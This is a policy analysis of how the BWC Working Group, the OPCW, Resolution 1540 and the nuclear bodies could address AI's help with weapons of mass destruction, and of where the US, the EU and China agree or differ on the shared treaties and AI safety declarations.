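BWC members hold a review conference about every five years. The ninth, in 2022, set up a Working Group, open to all members, to recommend ways to strengthen the convention. The group's seven topics include scientific developments, national implementation, and compliance and verification. According to the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), the conference gave the group 15 days of substantive meetings a year and urged it to finish before the end of 2025 if possible. The group works by consensus, so any member can block its report.

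The group missed that date. When its seventh session ended on 12 December 2025, delegates had reached only page 21 of a 29-page draft and had agreed on about half the text, according to Richard Guthrie, who reports on BWC meetings for CBW Events. They adopted a short procedural report and scheduled another session for February, which added no meeting time because its days were taken from the session planned for August. SIPRI attributes the failure to adopt a substantive report to procedural deadlocks, which also dominated the annual meeting of BWC members the following week.

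### What the draft would ask governments to do

The chair's draft of 1 October 2025 shows the general design of the package, but delegates have since revised the wording many times. Its section on science and technology refers to "emerging and converging technologies" but does not name AI. It encourages governments to monitor these technologies, share their national approaches and use forecasting techniques to spot possible misuse early.

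One paragraph that comes closer to regulation says governments should consider national circumstances and relevant international instruments "while developing necessary measures at the national level to prohibit and prevent" intentional misuse of biology arising from these technologies. The wording implies that governments are developing such measures, but the paragraph doesn't specify any. Another paragraph encourages governments to update their laws on the oversight of dual-use materials, technologies and science. A government could do so by requiring AI developers to test biological models before release, or by revising its laboratory rules without regulating AI.

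These are recommendations to the next review conference. Adopting them would not amend the treaty, but it could affect how the treaty is interpreted, as decisions at earlier review conferences did for Article III. If BWC members agreed that governments need national measures against the misuse of new technologies, it would be easier to argue that Article IV's duty to prevent biological weapons covers AI models.

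### The proposed advisory mechanism

The part of the package most relevant to AI is a permanent scientific advisory mechanism, which the BWC has never had. In the October draft, each member state may nominate one expert to a Review Group, which first assesses the assigned topics. A Reporting Committee of up to 25 independent experts then studies the same topics and reports to the member states. Temporary working groups of up to 15 people, formed for specialised questions, could include outside experts, such as AI company researchers who are citizens of a BWC member state.

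The mechanism would have no power to make policy. It could advise on scientific risks and benefits and on how governments regulate science and technology, so it could compare the American, European and Chinese rules for AI developers. Its experts would adopt reports by consensus but include minority views, so a single expert could not easily keep a finding out.

The experts could not decide on their own to study AI, however. Under the October draft, a review conference or special conference chooses broad themes by consensus, and the annual meetings of members may assign specific topics within them. One government could therefore keep AI off the list of themes. In February 2026 some delegates wanted to delete the words "by consensus" because they thought the Working Group should not tell a review conference how to make decisions, while others wanted to keep the words.

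To get round this problem, Cassidy Nelson, a biosecurity specialist on the panel documented by UNIDIR, recommended that BWC members name the convergence of AI and the life sciences as the mechanism's first theme when they create it, so that they don't spend another year deciding what it should study. Another panellist, Sana Zakaria, asked that governments promptly receive the mechanism's findings on AI design tools so that they could find gaps in their own laws. Both proposals seem sensible, but the first still needs every member's consent.

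### The 2026 sessions

Delegates moved faster in 2026. By the third day of the February session, they had provisionally agreed on about 70% of the draft, according to CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). They decided that members' regular contributions would pay for experts on the Reporting Committee. They also agreed that a temporary working group would need 60 days' notice before it met, unless its members accepted less. An earlier proposal would have allowed emergency meetings, but delegates would have had to define an emergency. The compromise is useful for AI because a new model could raise an urgent question between scheduled meetings.

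The chair, Ambassador Frederico Meyer of Brazil, opened the August session by citing recent reports that researchers had used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature. He warned of a growing gap between such capabilities and governments' ability to prevent their misuse. Delegates then visibly frustrated him by spending much of the day reopening paragraphs they had accepted in informal talks.

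By the end of the session, delegates had agreed formally or informally on 93.5% of the text, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The package was further from adoption than this figure suggests, because members accepted each paragraph on the assumption that they would later agree on the whole document. If they don't, no member has to stand by the paragraphs it accepted. The remaining text also included some of the hardest questions.

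The advisory mechanism was one of the more successful parts of the August talks. Delegates agreed that the Review Group would report every year and that each review conference would receive a five-year compilation. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) also reports measurable progress on the mechanism, but says controls on transfers of biological materials and technology remained deeply contested.

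Delegates had still not settled the role of consensus in the new bodies or the powers of the annual meetings. Those powers matter for AI because an annual meeting could give the experts a new topic without waiting up to five years for a review conference. They had also not agreed on parts of the text about trade restrictions and a trust fund for scientific cooperation. Iran and Russia had raised objections in several recent sessions, and the United States opposed some widely supported wording in August.

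The final session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026, with five days to complete the report. In a video address, UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned that AI and other innovations were making biology's destructive capability "more accessible, and faster to unleash than ever before". Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat* reports that he urged delegates to reach consensus that week so that the 2027 review conference could adopt the recommendations. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who chaired the 2022 conference, had warned in August that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

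### Extending the Tianjin Guidelines to AI developers

BWC members could also influence AI developers through codes of conduct. The best-known model is the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for Codes of Conduct for Scientists, ten voluntary principles from 2021. Tianjin University, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of science academies, developed them. Under the principles, scientists and their institutions should consider the risk of misuse throughout a project, including when they publish the results.

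Nelson considers the guidelines excellent but too focused on laboratory workers. She argues that much of the risk now comes from computer scientists and AI engineers with no biosecurity training. She recommends that the Working Group's text on codes of conduct expressly include "professionals in artificial intelligence and computational biology". Governments would then encourage their AI industries to adopt similar codes for training and releasing biological models.

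The Tianjin principles would need little change to apply to these models. A developer could assess a model's possible misuse before training it, much as a biologist does before an experiment. The advice on publishing results could apply to releasing model weights, though anyone who downloads the weights can run the model immediately. The principles would still be voluntary and would probably most influence developers who were already careful. They could also give employees and research funders an agreed standard to cite when objecting to a release.

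Governments have struggled to agree on how to mention the Tianjin guidelines. The October 2025 draft "welcomed" them as one useful model for voluntary use. By August 2026 theEU-style wording had been replaced with "acknowledge", and China said it could accept nothing weaker because earlier text had used "endorse". Iran preferred to "take note" of the guidelines, while the United States proposed deleting the sentence, even though an American university had helped write them. BWC members might find it easier to add AI developers to the text on codes of conduct if they didn't mention the Tianjin guidelines.

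Geoffrey Otim, another member of the panel, proposed a more demanding safety framework for AI tools that design biological material. It would harmonise safety filters, definitions of prohibited areas, audit expectations, and rules on how much access different users get. The October draft is less specific about developers' responsibilities. BWC members would need technical help to write such standards, and they have no body that could check whether companies follow them.

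Nelson also suggested counting cloud computing and secure access to AI models as scientific assistance under Article X, the BWC's provision on peaceful exchange. Researchers in poorer countries could then use advanced tools while the provider kept its safeguards. But a provider or its government can withdraw access overnight, as happened with Anthropic's models.

Some of this work also happens in unofficial talks. During 2025, a working group from a trilateral dialogue organised by the policy organisations INHR and CNAS met experts on AI and biology in Geneva, in Shanghai and online to develop proposals for governments. Its members took part as individuals, so they could explore ideas more freely than diplomats but could not commit any government to them.

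### The OPCW

Unlike the BWC, the OPCW has a permanent Scientific Advisory Board. The board first devoted a whole section of a major report to big data and AI in 2018. Its 2023 report recommended that the OPCW closely monitor AI-assisted chemistry. The review conferences that received these reports both ended without an agreed final document that could have endorsed the advice.

The OPCW's Director-General can commission expert work without waiting for such an agreement. In July 2024 he announced a temporary working group on AI, with 15 members from 14 countries and a mandate for all of 2025. The United States and the EU helped fund the group and China hosted its second meeting, a small example of all three supporting the same work on AI and weapons.

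Eight of the 16 recommendations in the group's March 2026 report concern the OPCW's own tools and staff, including software to process member states' declarations, simulations to train inspectors and a secure chatbot for employees. These may help the organisation enforce the chemical weapons ban, but they do little to change what commercial AI models will help people do.

Other proposals could affect developers more directly. The group wants the OPCW to keep a list of companies that offer AI tools for planning chemical synthesis, with particular attention to tools the public can use without an identity check. Staff would explain the risks to these companies and encourage them to adopt safeguards. The OPCW would also develop a list of warning signs, including unusual patterns of questions on synthesis platforms, to help national authorities recognise misuse. It would share best practices with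 governments and pair countries that have advanced AI expertise with those still building it.

Companies would be free to ignore this advice, and OPCW inspectors could not check on them, because a developer that only writes software normally has no chemical site to declare. The OPCW presentation *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the advisers' analysis as purely scientific and leaves political considerations to the Director-General and member states. The report therefore contains technical reasons for governments to act but does not propose requirements for AI companies.

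The OPCW has also held meetings on AI. In October 2024, it and Morocco hosted a global conference in Rabat, with 190 participants from 46 member states. It held a workshop with China on AI and chemical safety in Shanghai from 17 to 20 June 2025 (OPCW, 2025). Four days later, the advisers began a three-day meeting in the same city, at a centre for AI cooperation among the BRICS group of emerging economies (OPCW, *Summary of the Second Meeting*, 2025). In 2026, the OPCW devoted its annual workshop in Seoul on the peaceful use of chemistry to AI for the first time (Indian Chemical News, *AI reshapes future of chemistry as global experts gather in Seoul*, 2026).

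China hosted another international workshop on AI and chemical safety in Hangzhou in September 2026. Xie Yuansheng, a vice minister of industry and information technology, said China was ready to help develop AI "public goods" for the prohibition of chemical weapons and to help developing countries close gaps in digital skills, according to eHangzhou's *China to promote intl cooperation in creating AI public goods* (2026). This offer to share tools would not require Chinese developers to change how they test or release their models.

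### Resolution 1540

In 2016, the Security Council called on states to take rapid advances in science and technology into account when they implement Resolution 1540. This call gives governments a reason to consider AI but does not specify which controls they need.

Countries could report their AI rules without a new resolution, even if the existing resolution's committee remains reluctant to discuss new technologies. The committee records each country's measures in a standard table, which includes entries for intangible transfers of technology and catch-all controls. A government that required a licence to send controlled know-how through a chatbot could report the requirement under those entries. But the committee designed the table before today's AI models existed, and export entries are poorly suited to recording a rule about testing models before release.

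The committee could ask governments a more direct question, such as whether their laws on assisting weapons development apply to AI services. The answers would show where national laws differ. The Council wants a comprehensive review of the resolution's implementation before December 2027, which would be an obvious time to ask.

### The nuclear bodies

When nuclear diplomats discuss AI, they usually focus on command systems and the decision to launch a weapon. In November 2024, for example, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. That statement does not cover the risk that an AI model could help a private group or a country without nuclear weapons build a bomb.

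The parties to the NPT hold a review conference about every five years, most recently in April and May 2026. These conferences adopt final documents by consensus, which the 2015 and 2022 conferences failed to reach. A final document can commit governments politically to address AI-assisted proliferation, but it cannot by itself impose duties on companies. The NPT also contains less text on private conduct than the BWC or CWC, so a conference would have less to build on.

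The IAEA works on AI mainly as a tool for inspectors and the nuclear industry. For instance, it has developed software to help inspectors review surveillance footage. Its safeguards could also reveal some AI-assisted weapons work, because a country that secretly used a model's advice to enrich uranium would still need material and equipment.

Many countries have also accepted an Additional Protocol to their safeguards agreements, which requires them to declare certain nuclear research even if it involves no nuclear material. This rule could cover a government project that used AI to develop an enrichment process. It does not cover basic theoretical research or the release of a general chatbot. The protocol is therefore more useful for finding a state's undeclared programme than for regulating an AI developer.

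The Nuclear Suppliers Group could add specialised nuclear software to its control lists through its normal procedures. This could matter a great deal because the United States, China and the EU's member states all take part. But the group decides by consensus, so Russia, which also takes part, could block the change. An entry narrow enough for every participant to accept would probably cover purpose-built software and leave out general-purpose models.

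### How quickly can each body act?

AI developers release new models faster than any of these bodies can negotiate. Nelson contrasts AI updates, which take weeks, with diplomatic cycles, which take years, and the record since 2023 supports her. The BWC Working Group first met in March 2023 and was still negotiating its report in December 2026. In that time, China's TC260 published three versions of its AI safety framework, between 2024 and 2026, and the US government restricted access to two Anthropic models in June 2026, shortly after their release.

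The OPCW's advisers were quicker than the BWC's negotiators because they did not need every government to agree on their text, but their group still took 20 months from its announcement to its final report. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 during the group's mandate and Claude Fable 5 about three months after the group reported. At this pace, evaluations of particular models will go out of date quickly, while advice on how to test models or report misuse may last longer.

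| Body | How it decides | Next main opportunity |
|---|---|---|
| BWC members | Consensus | Review conference in 2027, then 2032 |
| OPCW | Director-General can commission advice; member states set policy | Annual conferences; next review conference due in 2028 |
| Security Council, on Resolution 1540 | Nine votes and no veto | Any time; implementation review due before December 2027 |
| NPT parties | Consensus at review conferences | Next review conference due around 2031 |
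| IAEA | Board of Governors and annual conference | Regular meetings each year |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | Consensus | Annual plenary meetings |

Even if BWC members adopt the package in 2027, the advisory mechanism's first advice would probably not arrive until 2028. Under the October 2025 draft, the Review Group would normally meet within 90 days of the conference, and the Reporting Committee would then meet twice before reporting to the next annual meeting. Governments would still have to decide whether to follow the advice.

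The delay could be much longer if the 2027 conference only starts another round of talks. In August the chair told delegates that they might need to find ways for that conference to put some decisions into effect immediately. Otherwise they would have to wait for the Eleventh Review Conference in 2032.

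## Where do the three disagree about the treaties they share?

The United States, the EU and China all accept the weapons bans but disagree about how to carry them out. China accuses Western governments of using export controls to hold back developing countries. It also wants a binding system to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), but in 2001 the United States rejected the only detailed proposal for one. The United States and China each question whether the other obeys the treaty. The EU sides with the United States on export controls but is closer to China in wanting binding verification. These disputes are older than today's AI models, but they would all make it harder to base AI rules on the treaties.

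### Export controls and peaceful exchange

Article X of the BWC promises peaceful exchange and requires members to avoid hampering each other's economic and technological development. Article III bans them from helping others get biological weapons. These duties are hard to reconcile when a foreign laboratory orders a machine that could make either vaccines or weapons.

The United States and the EU argue that a government can honour Article III only if it checks who is buying such a machine and why, so they see export licensing as a way to carry out the treaty. They add that licensing helps trade, because companies are more willing to sell sensitive equipment when a government has checked the buyer.

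China has an extensive export control system of its own, and objects mainly to small groups of countries setting the rules for everyone else. Most BWC members are outside the Australia Group and have no say in its lists. A country that cannot buy a listed item has no BWC body to appeal to. In its 2025 white paper, China's State Council Information Office supports the view of many developing countries that universal, non-discriminatory agreements are the best way to deal with proliferation.

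The white paper's language about the Australia Group is fairly polite. It encourages the group and similar bodies to stay technical and not to interfere with peaceful uses or normal trade. Elsewhere it accuses "a handful of countries" of restricting developing countries' access to technology "in the name of nonproliferation". It also repeatedly blames "a certain country" for damaging arms control. *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda* (Mokry, 2025) identifies that country as the United States.

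China's record weakens its objection to exporters' clubs. It takes part in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose membership is also limited, and in 2004 it applied to join the Missile Technology Control Regime, whose members did not admit it. But developing countries that belong to none of these groups can make the same objection more consistently. Mokry reads the white paper's emphasis on fairness as a deliberate appeal to them, though little is known about how they have responded.

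### The General Assembly resolutions

China has taken the dispute to the UN General Assembly four times. Its first resolution, *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (2021), passed by 78 votes to 53, with 32 abstentions. The United States and the EU's member states voted against it. The white paper describes this as broad support, but well under half of the UN's 193 members voted for the resolution.

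The Assembly adopted further versions in 2022, 2024 and 2026. The white paper says the 2022 and 2024 versions passed by an "overwhelming majority". The UN General Assembly record for the 2024 draft lists 28 sponsors, including China, Russia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Cuba. Brazil, India, Indonesia and South Africa, which are among the most influential developing countries, are not on the list.

Much of the text that the UN General Assembly adopted in 2024 should be uncontroversial. The Assembly reaffirmed that nonproliferation measures should not hamper peaceful cooperation, and that nobody should abuse the right to peaceful uses for proliferation. Resolution 1540, which the United States and France voted for in 2004, contains almost the same statement. The Assembly also urged governments not to maintain restrictions "incompatible with the obligations undertaken", a phrase that closely follows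 Article XI of the CWC. Western governments could accept that wording too, since they consider their controls compatible with the treaties.

They object to the text around these passages. The Assembly noted with concern "undue and increasing restrictions" on exports to developing countries, and attempts to impose them through nonproliferation control arrangements, a phrase that plainly includes the Australia Group. The Assembly also welcomed a proposal for a mechanism to promote full implementation of Article X and suggested that governments might draw up guiding principles. Western governments fear that such a mechanism would let other countries challenge individual licence refusals, which often rest on secret intelligence about the buyer.

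The resolutions are not legally binding, and neither they nor the BWC define an "undue" restriction. As long as each government decides for itself whether a refusal is justified, China can call a control a breach of Article X while the United States calls the same control compliance with Article III.

### Chips and models

AI has made this argument more heated. When the United States first restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, BIS named weapons of mass destruction among the military uses it wanted to prevent. It tightened the rules again on 2 December 2024, the same day the General Assembly adopted the third resolution. China responded the next day by banning exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, citing their military uses.

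The latest resolution passed on 4 December 2026, Beijing time. According to Xinhua, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun linked it to the rapid development of AI and a widening technology gap between rich and poor countries. He said the high vote in favor, for which he gave no count, showed opposition to the abuse of export controls and to a "technology iron curtain". When the resolution cleared its committee a month earlier, his colleague Mao Ning had described it more diplomatically as a way to balance development and security, according to the Chinese business news outlet Yicai.

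Article X gives China little legal help against the chip controls. It covers exchange for the peaceful use of biological agents and toxins, and most AI chips are unrelated to either. China's resolutions are broader, covering materials, equipment and technology for peaceful purposes. China would have a stronger case under Article X against the January 2025 American controls on laboratory instruments, which BIS justified only partly by the risk of biological weapons.

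However, the chip controls make the older biological controls harder to defend. The United States uses the chip controls to slow China's military progress in AI, while the biological controls are meant to stop people from making pathogens. When American officials justify both as nonproliferation measures, a government that distrusts the chip controls has a reason to distrust the Australia Group as well. The EU has an interest in keeping the two sets of controls separate because it relies on the group's lists for its own export law.

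The same division has appeared in votes about AI. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that a General Assembly committee approved a draft on non-military AI in November by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. The United States and the EU had objected. The count was close to that of the 2021 vote on peaceful uses, although the draft concerned the UN's role in AI discussions, not weapons.

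### Would a list of dangerous capabilities be a new Australia Group?

If the United States and the EU agreed on a list of AI capabilities that could help with biological weapons, and asked developers to restrict models that had them, China could make the same complaint it makes about the Australia Group. The white paper's chapter on AI and other emerging fields already argues that exclusive rules "formulated by certain country blocs cannot replace universally accepted international norms".

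The complaint would be strongest for specialised biological models, because they plainly fall within peaceful biology. A vaccine institute in a developing country could cite Article X if it lost access to one. Its claim to a general chatbot would be weaker, because most uses of a chatbot don't involve biological agents. A list could also affect Chinese companies that publish their weights, and China could present open publication as the fullest possible exchange of information. Western governments could answer that Article X protects only peaceful purposes, and that China's own resolution warns against abusing them.

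How governments used the list would matter more than its contents. If developers used it to choose tests and applied the same safeguards to every user, a researcher in Brazil would face the same limits as one in Boston. That would be easier to reconcile with Article X than the June 2026 letter to Anthropic, which restricted foreigners regardless of their purpose. But many safeguards for dual-use capabilities depend on giving vetted researchers more access than the public. If nearly all the vetted institutions were in rich countries, developing countries would have good reason to complain again.

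Governments could avoid part of the problem by drafting the list in a body open to all members of the relevant treaty. For chemical weapons, they could start from the CWC schedules, which all three accept. But that process would be slow, and for biology the proposed advisory mechanism would need consensus to take up the subject. The United States might also refuse to let a list drawn up with China and Russia limit its export policy. Governments would be more likely to agree on a shared list that expressly leaves export decisions to each of them, but it would not settle anything about chips or access to models.

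### The 2001 protocol

BWC members came closest to agreeing on verification in 2001. They had been negotiating since 1995, and the chair had produced a complete draft of a protocol, a legally binding addition to the treaty. The draft would have required governments to declare their most relevant biological facilities and accept visits to them, and it would have created an organisation that could investigate suspected breaches.

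In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft and said that redrafting could not fix it. American negotiators argued that inspectors would be unlikely to catch a cheater, because a weapons programme can use the same equipment as a vaccine plant and needs no large stockpile. They also argued that visits could expose secrets from American biodefence work and the country's large biotechnology industry. Supporters replied that no system could catch every violation, but that declarations and visits would make cheating riskier and give honest governments a way to answer suspicions.

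The dispute was also about export controls. The United States feared that the protocol would weaken the Australia Group, while China and several other countries wanted stronger limits on trade restrictions. The EU was willing to accept the compromise. The talks collapsed without the United States. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, discussions of verification have been largely stagnant since, and the BWC is essentially a gentleman's agreement.

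China still wants a binding protocol with an effective verification mechanism. The white paper also supports a dedicated global agency for biological arms control and biosecurity. This fits China's record on chemical weapons, where it accepts more inspections than any other country. But China risks little by calling for a protocol while the United States opposes one, and nobody has recently tested how much access to its biological laboratories it would allow. The EU also has legally binding verification as a long-term aim, but puts more effort into practical steps that members might accept sooner.

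### The American AI verification plan

President Trump seemed to change the American position in a speech to the General Assembly on 23 September 2025. He said the United States would lead other countries in enforcing the Biological Weapons Convention and would develop "an AI verification system that everyone can trust" (quoted in Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?*). The Washington Times (2025) reported that the plan would include a meeting with world leaders.

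He gave few details. *A very thin gruel indeed*, a commentary on the chemical and biological disarmament website The Trench, notes that he spent less than two minutes on the subject and that neither the White House nor the State Department released a document explaining the plan. At the General Assembly's disarmament committee that autumn, the United States invited other countries to join the initiative, according to SIPRI. It is still unclear which governments, if any, accepted.

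China published its white paper two months after the speech, repeating its call for a binding protocol without mentioning the American plan. The EU doesn't appear to have endorsed or rejected the plan. It prefers verification through the treaty, so it would have reason to ask how a project led by one BWC member would fit with the treaty's Working Group, which was already discussing compliance.

NTI welcomed the announcement, partly because a head of state had made biological weapons a priority. It has recommended using AI to look for signs of high-risk or illicit biological work, and it is developing a pilot project. Such software could, for example, compare a country's annual BWC reports with scientific papers and find a laboratory the government had not mentioned.

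That would be useful, but it would not be verification on its own, because the missing laboratory might be an oversight and someone would still need the right to visit it. Georgetown Security Studies Review argues that AI can't create a verification regime that BWC members have not agreed to, although it could build trust by improving how they collect and interpret information. Even this requires members to trust the system. If an American agency chose the model and the data, China would have little reason to accept its conclusions, and the United States would have just as little reason to accept those of a Chinese system.

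The American plan would use AI to watch biological laboratories, while the 2001 draft protocol covered facilities that handle biological agents. Neither would check whether AI developers keep their models from helping with weapons. Members could write a new protocol that also required governments to declare powerful biological models and their safeguards, but that would strengthen the American objection about business secrets, since an AI company's weights and test results are among its most valuable property. A general statement about how a government oversees such models would reveal much less. If members agreed to change the forms, governments could add this statement to their annual BWC reports without waiting for a protocol.

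*Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* (Lewis, 2026) dismisses calls for an international agreement on AI and biological weapons as disconnected from reality. The experience of 2001 supports this view for agreements that depend on inspections, but the view is less persuasive against modest measures such as reporting.

### Accusations about compliance

In its annual compliance reports, the US State Department has long questioned China's record on biological weapons. It assesses that China had an offensive programme from the early 1950s until at least the late 1980s. If so, the programme continued illegally after China joined the BWC in 1984. The State Department says it lacks the information to determine whether China eliminated the programme. It has also raised concerns about toxin research with possible weapons uses at Chinese military medical institutions.

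The State Department's findings on China are weaker than its findings on Russia and North Korea, which it accuses of having active offensive programmes. Its reports on China describe unanswered questions and dual-use research. Much of the evidence is classified, so outsiders cannot judge how strong it is.

China denies ever having had an offensive programme and says it has always complied fully with the BWC. It adds that it has submitted national reports every year, while the United States has blocked the verification that could settle such questions. It has demanded more information about American-funded laboratories abroad and about Fort Detrick, which was the centre of the American biological weapons programme until 1969 and is now a biodefence site. In March 2022 a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that the United States had 336 such laboratories in 30 countries, including Ukraine.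 The United States says the laboratories it supports abroad work on public health and on securing dangerous pathogens. The UN's disarmament chief said she knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine.

Russia took its own allegations about Ukraine to the Security Council in November 2022, the first use of the complaint procedure in Article VI of the BWC. Only Russia and China voted for an investigation. The United States, Britain and France voted against it, and the other ten members abstained, including Ireland, the only EU country on the Council besides France. China argued that an investigation could resolve the doubts, while the Western governments said there was no credible evidence to investigate.

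The dispute over the origin of Covid-19 has added to the mistrust. In his 2025 speech, Trump blamed the pandemic on "reckless experiments overseas" shortly before he announced the verification plan. China rejects the claim that the virus came from one of its laboratories. Even if it did, an accident during peaceful research would not breach the BWC. But by presenting the two subjects together, Trump gave China a reason to see the plan as directed against it.

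The United States and China also disagree about the CWC and the NPT. The State Department has raised concerns under the CWC about Chinese research on toxins and drug-based agents that could incapacitate people. China says that American and British help with Australia's nuclear-powered submarines goes against the purpose of the NPT because it would transfer weapons-grade uranium to a country without nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and Australia reply that the treaty doesn't prohibit naval reactors and that they will work with the IAEA on safeguards.

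The three also disagree about who should decide whether someone has broken the rules. In 2018 CWC members voted 82 to 24 to let the OPCW identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. The United States and EU countries supported the decision, and China opposed it. China's white paper still objects to bypassing the investigation procedures written into the CWC. If the OPCW investigated whether someone had used an AI model to prepare a chemical attack, China could reject the findings on the same grounds.

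### Testing models without trust

The accusations would most hinder joint testing of AI models. A good test of whether a model can help with biological weapons contains questions and answers that could be useful to a weapons programme. American officials who suspect China has kept such a programme will not want to give those questions to a Chinese government laboratory. Chinese officials have similar suspicions about American biodefence work.

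Test results would also be sensitive. If a Chinese laboratory reported that a model had solved a difficult problem involving a dangerous pathogen, the State Department might treat the test as another example of worrying dual-use research. China could see the classified tests that American agencies run on commercial models the same way. Both governments therefore have a reason to say as little as possible about their tests, even when the only aim is to make a model safer.

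The two governments could still share less sensitive information. Each could explain which broad types of help it tests for, how it protects dangerous test questions and what it expects a developer to do after a bad result. It could also warn the other about a serious weakness in a widely used model without revealing the answers that exposed it. Neither government would have to withdraw its accusations to do this, but neither could independently confirm that the other had run the tests it described.

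## Do shared treaties give more common ground than AI documents?

The weapons treaties give the United States, the EU and China more common ground on what is prohibited, because all three accept the same binding definitions of chemical and biological weapons. AI documents are more useful on how developers should prevent misuse, but the detailed ones each come from one jurisdiction, and the few that all three accept are vague and voluntary. Experts from several countries tried to combine the two approaches in 2025. The American and Chinese governments resumed talks on AI risks in 2026, but they have said little in public about chemical or biological weapons.

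### Four tests

Signing the same text may give governments little common ground if nobody has to follow it. The table therefore applies four tests: whether the United States, the EU and China all accept the same wording, whether it has legal force, whether it applies to AI developers, and whether anyone can check compliance. For the treaties and Resolution 1540, EU acceptance means acceptance by its 27 member states.

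| | Same wording for all three? | Legal force | Reach to AI developers | Means of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BWC | Yes | Binds states | Only through national law | No inspectorate |
| CWC | Yes | Binds states | Through national law, which must punish assistance | OPCW inspects chemical sites |
| NPT | Same text, unequal duties | Binds states | Very little | IAEA inspects nuclear material, mainly in non-nuclear-weapon states |
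| Resolution 1540 | Yes | Binds UN members | Through national law, which must punish assistance | Committee reads national reports |
| NIST AI 800-1 | US only | Voluntary draft | Direct | None |
| EU Code of Practice | EU only | Voluntary route to meeting binding duties | Direct | AI Office, which can request information |
| China's Framework 2.0 | China only | Guidance | Direct | None of its own |
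| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | Yes | Political | General call for safety testing | None |
| Seoul ministerial statement (2024) | No, China did not join | Political | General | None |
| Paris statement (2025) | No, the US refused | Political | General | None |
| New Delhi declaration (2026) | Yes | Political | General and voluntary | None |
| Two UN resolutions on AI (2024) | Yes, without a vote | Not binding | Through governments | None |

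No text passes all four tests. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) comes closest, but its inspectors visit chemical plants rather than AI companies, and the criminal laws that implement it apply to an AI developer only when someone at the company knowingly helps with a chemical weapon.

Of the AI documents, the EU's code gives the most common ground. Although it is not a shared text, it has influence outside Europe because the AI Act applies to any company that puts a model on the EU market. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. The list of signatories that the European Commission published that August included no large Chinese developer. A Chinese company that offered a powerful enough model in the EU would still have the same legal duties as an American one.

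### Who signed the AI declarations?

The United States, China and the EU all signed the Bletchley Declaration at the first AI safety summit in November 2023, along with 26 other countries. The signatories were particularly concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They said developers of the most advanced models have an especially strong responsibility for safety, including testing. The declaration does not mention biological weapons or any weapons treaty.

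Ministers went much further at the Seoul summit in May 2024. They warned that AI models might meaningfully help non-state actors develop or use chemical or biological weapons, and stressed the importance of acting consistently with the CWC, the BWC and Resolution 1540. The American, European and Chinese misuse provisions lack this connection between AI safety and weapons law. The United States and the EU joined the statement, but China did not, although it took part in the meeting. China presumably had no objection to the treaties themselves, so it might accept the same sentence in a text it had helped to write.

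Sixteen companies made separate commitments in Seoul, including Zhipu AI from China, Mistral from France and most of the leading American developers. They promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below those thresholds. Each company chooses its own thresholds, and no outside body enforces the promise. Still, Zhipu AI accepted the same wording on intolerable risk as its American competitors, in the same week that the Chinese government did not join the ministers' statement.

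In Paris in February 2025, China and the EU were among about 60 signatories of a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, which the United States refused to sign. All three endorsed the New Delhi summit declaration in February 2026, as did more than 80 other countries and organisations, but it is mostly about spreading access to AI and its economic benefits and has no provision on weapons. The three accepted the same text at two of the four summits, and the older text is more useful for addressing weapons risks.

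The UN General Assembly has a better record of agreement. In March 2024 it adopted an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI without a vote, with China as a co-sponsor. In July it adopted a Chinese resolution on helping countries build AI capacity, which the United States co-sponsored. The American resolution encourages governments to promote testing and risk reduction before AI systems are deployed. Both resolutions cover only non-military AI. That would not exclude a terrorist's use of a commercial chatbot, but neither resolution addresses such use.

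Agreement at the UN has since weakened. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI by consensus, but six months later the United States voted against appointing the panel's members. The divided committee vote on AI in November 2026 suggests that states now find it harder to agree even on general wording than they did in 2024.

### The case for the treaties

A shared definition saves negotiators a lot of work. For example, American, French and Chinese evaluators would not have to argue about whether a test of an AI model should cover poisoning with an ordinary industrial chemical, because under the CWC such a chemical is already a chemical weapon when it is used to poison people.

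The treaties also last longer than AI policies. The United States signed the Bletchley Declaration under President Biden and refused the Paris statement 15 months later under President Trump. Either president could change position without notifying anyone. A state leaving the BWC, the CWC or the NPT must give about three months' notice and explain which extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003, but no state has withdrawn from the BWC or the CWC.

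This agreement is limited, however, because the treaties set no rules for testing or releasing an AI model, and governments dispute how to carry out some of the articles they share. A joint statement that only reaffirmed the BWC would therefore be easy to sign but would not change what any AI company does.

### The case for AI documents

The NIST draft, the EU's code and China's Framework all address developers before anyone has committed a crime. All three treat help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons as a serious risk and recommend safeguards. The safeguards differ somewhat, with the Framework putting more emphasis on training data and the EU's code on capability tests. Still, an engineer could plan some work from any of the three documents, but not from the treaties.

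These documents seem to have converged without citing one another. Some of the convergence probably comes from borrowing, since the first version of China's Framework uses the same four verbs as Biden's executive order, and the EU's recital follows a G7 text. Borrowed wording is weak evidence that the governments reached the same view independently, but it suggests that officials in one jurisdiction find another's wording usable, which matters more to anyone drafting a joint text.

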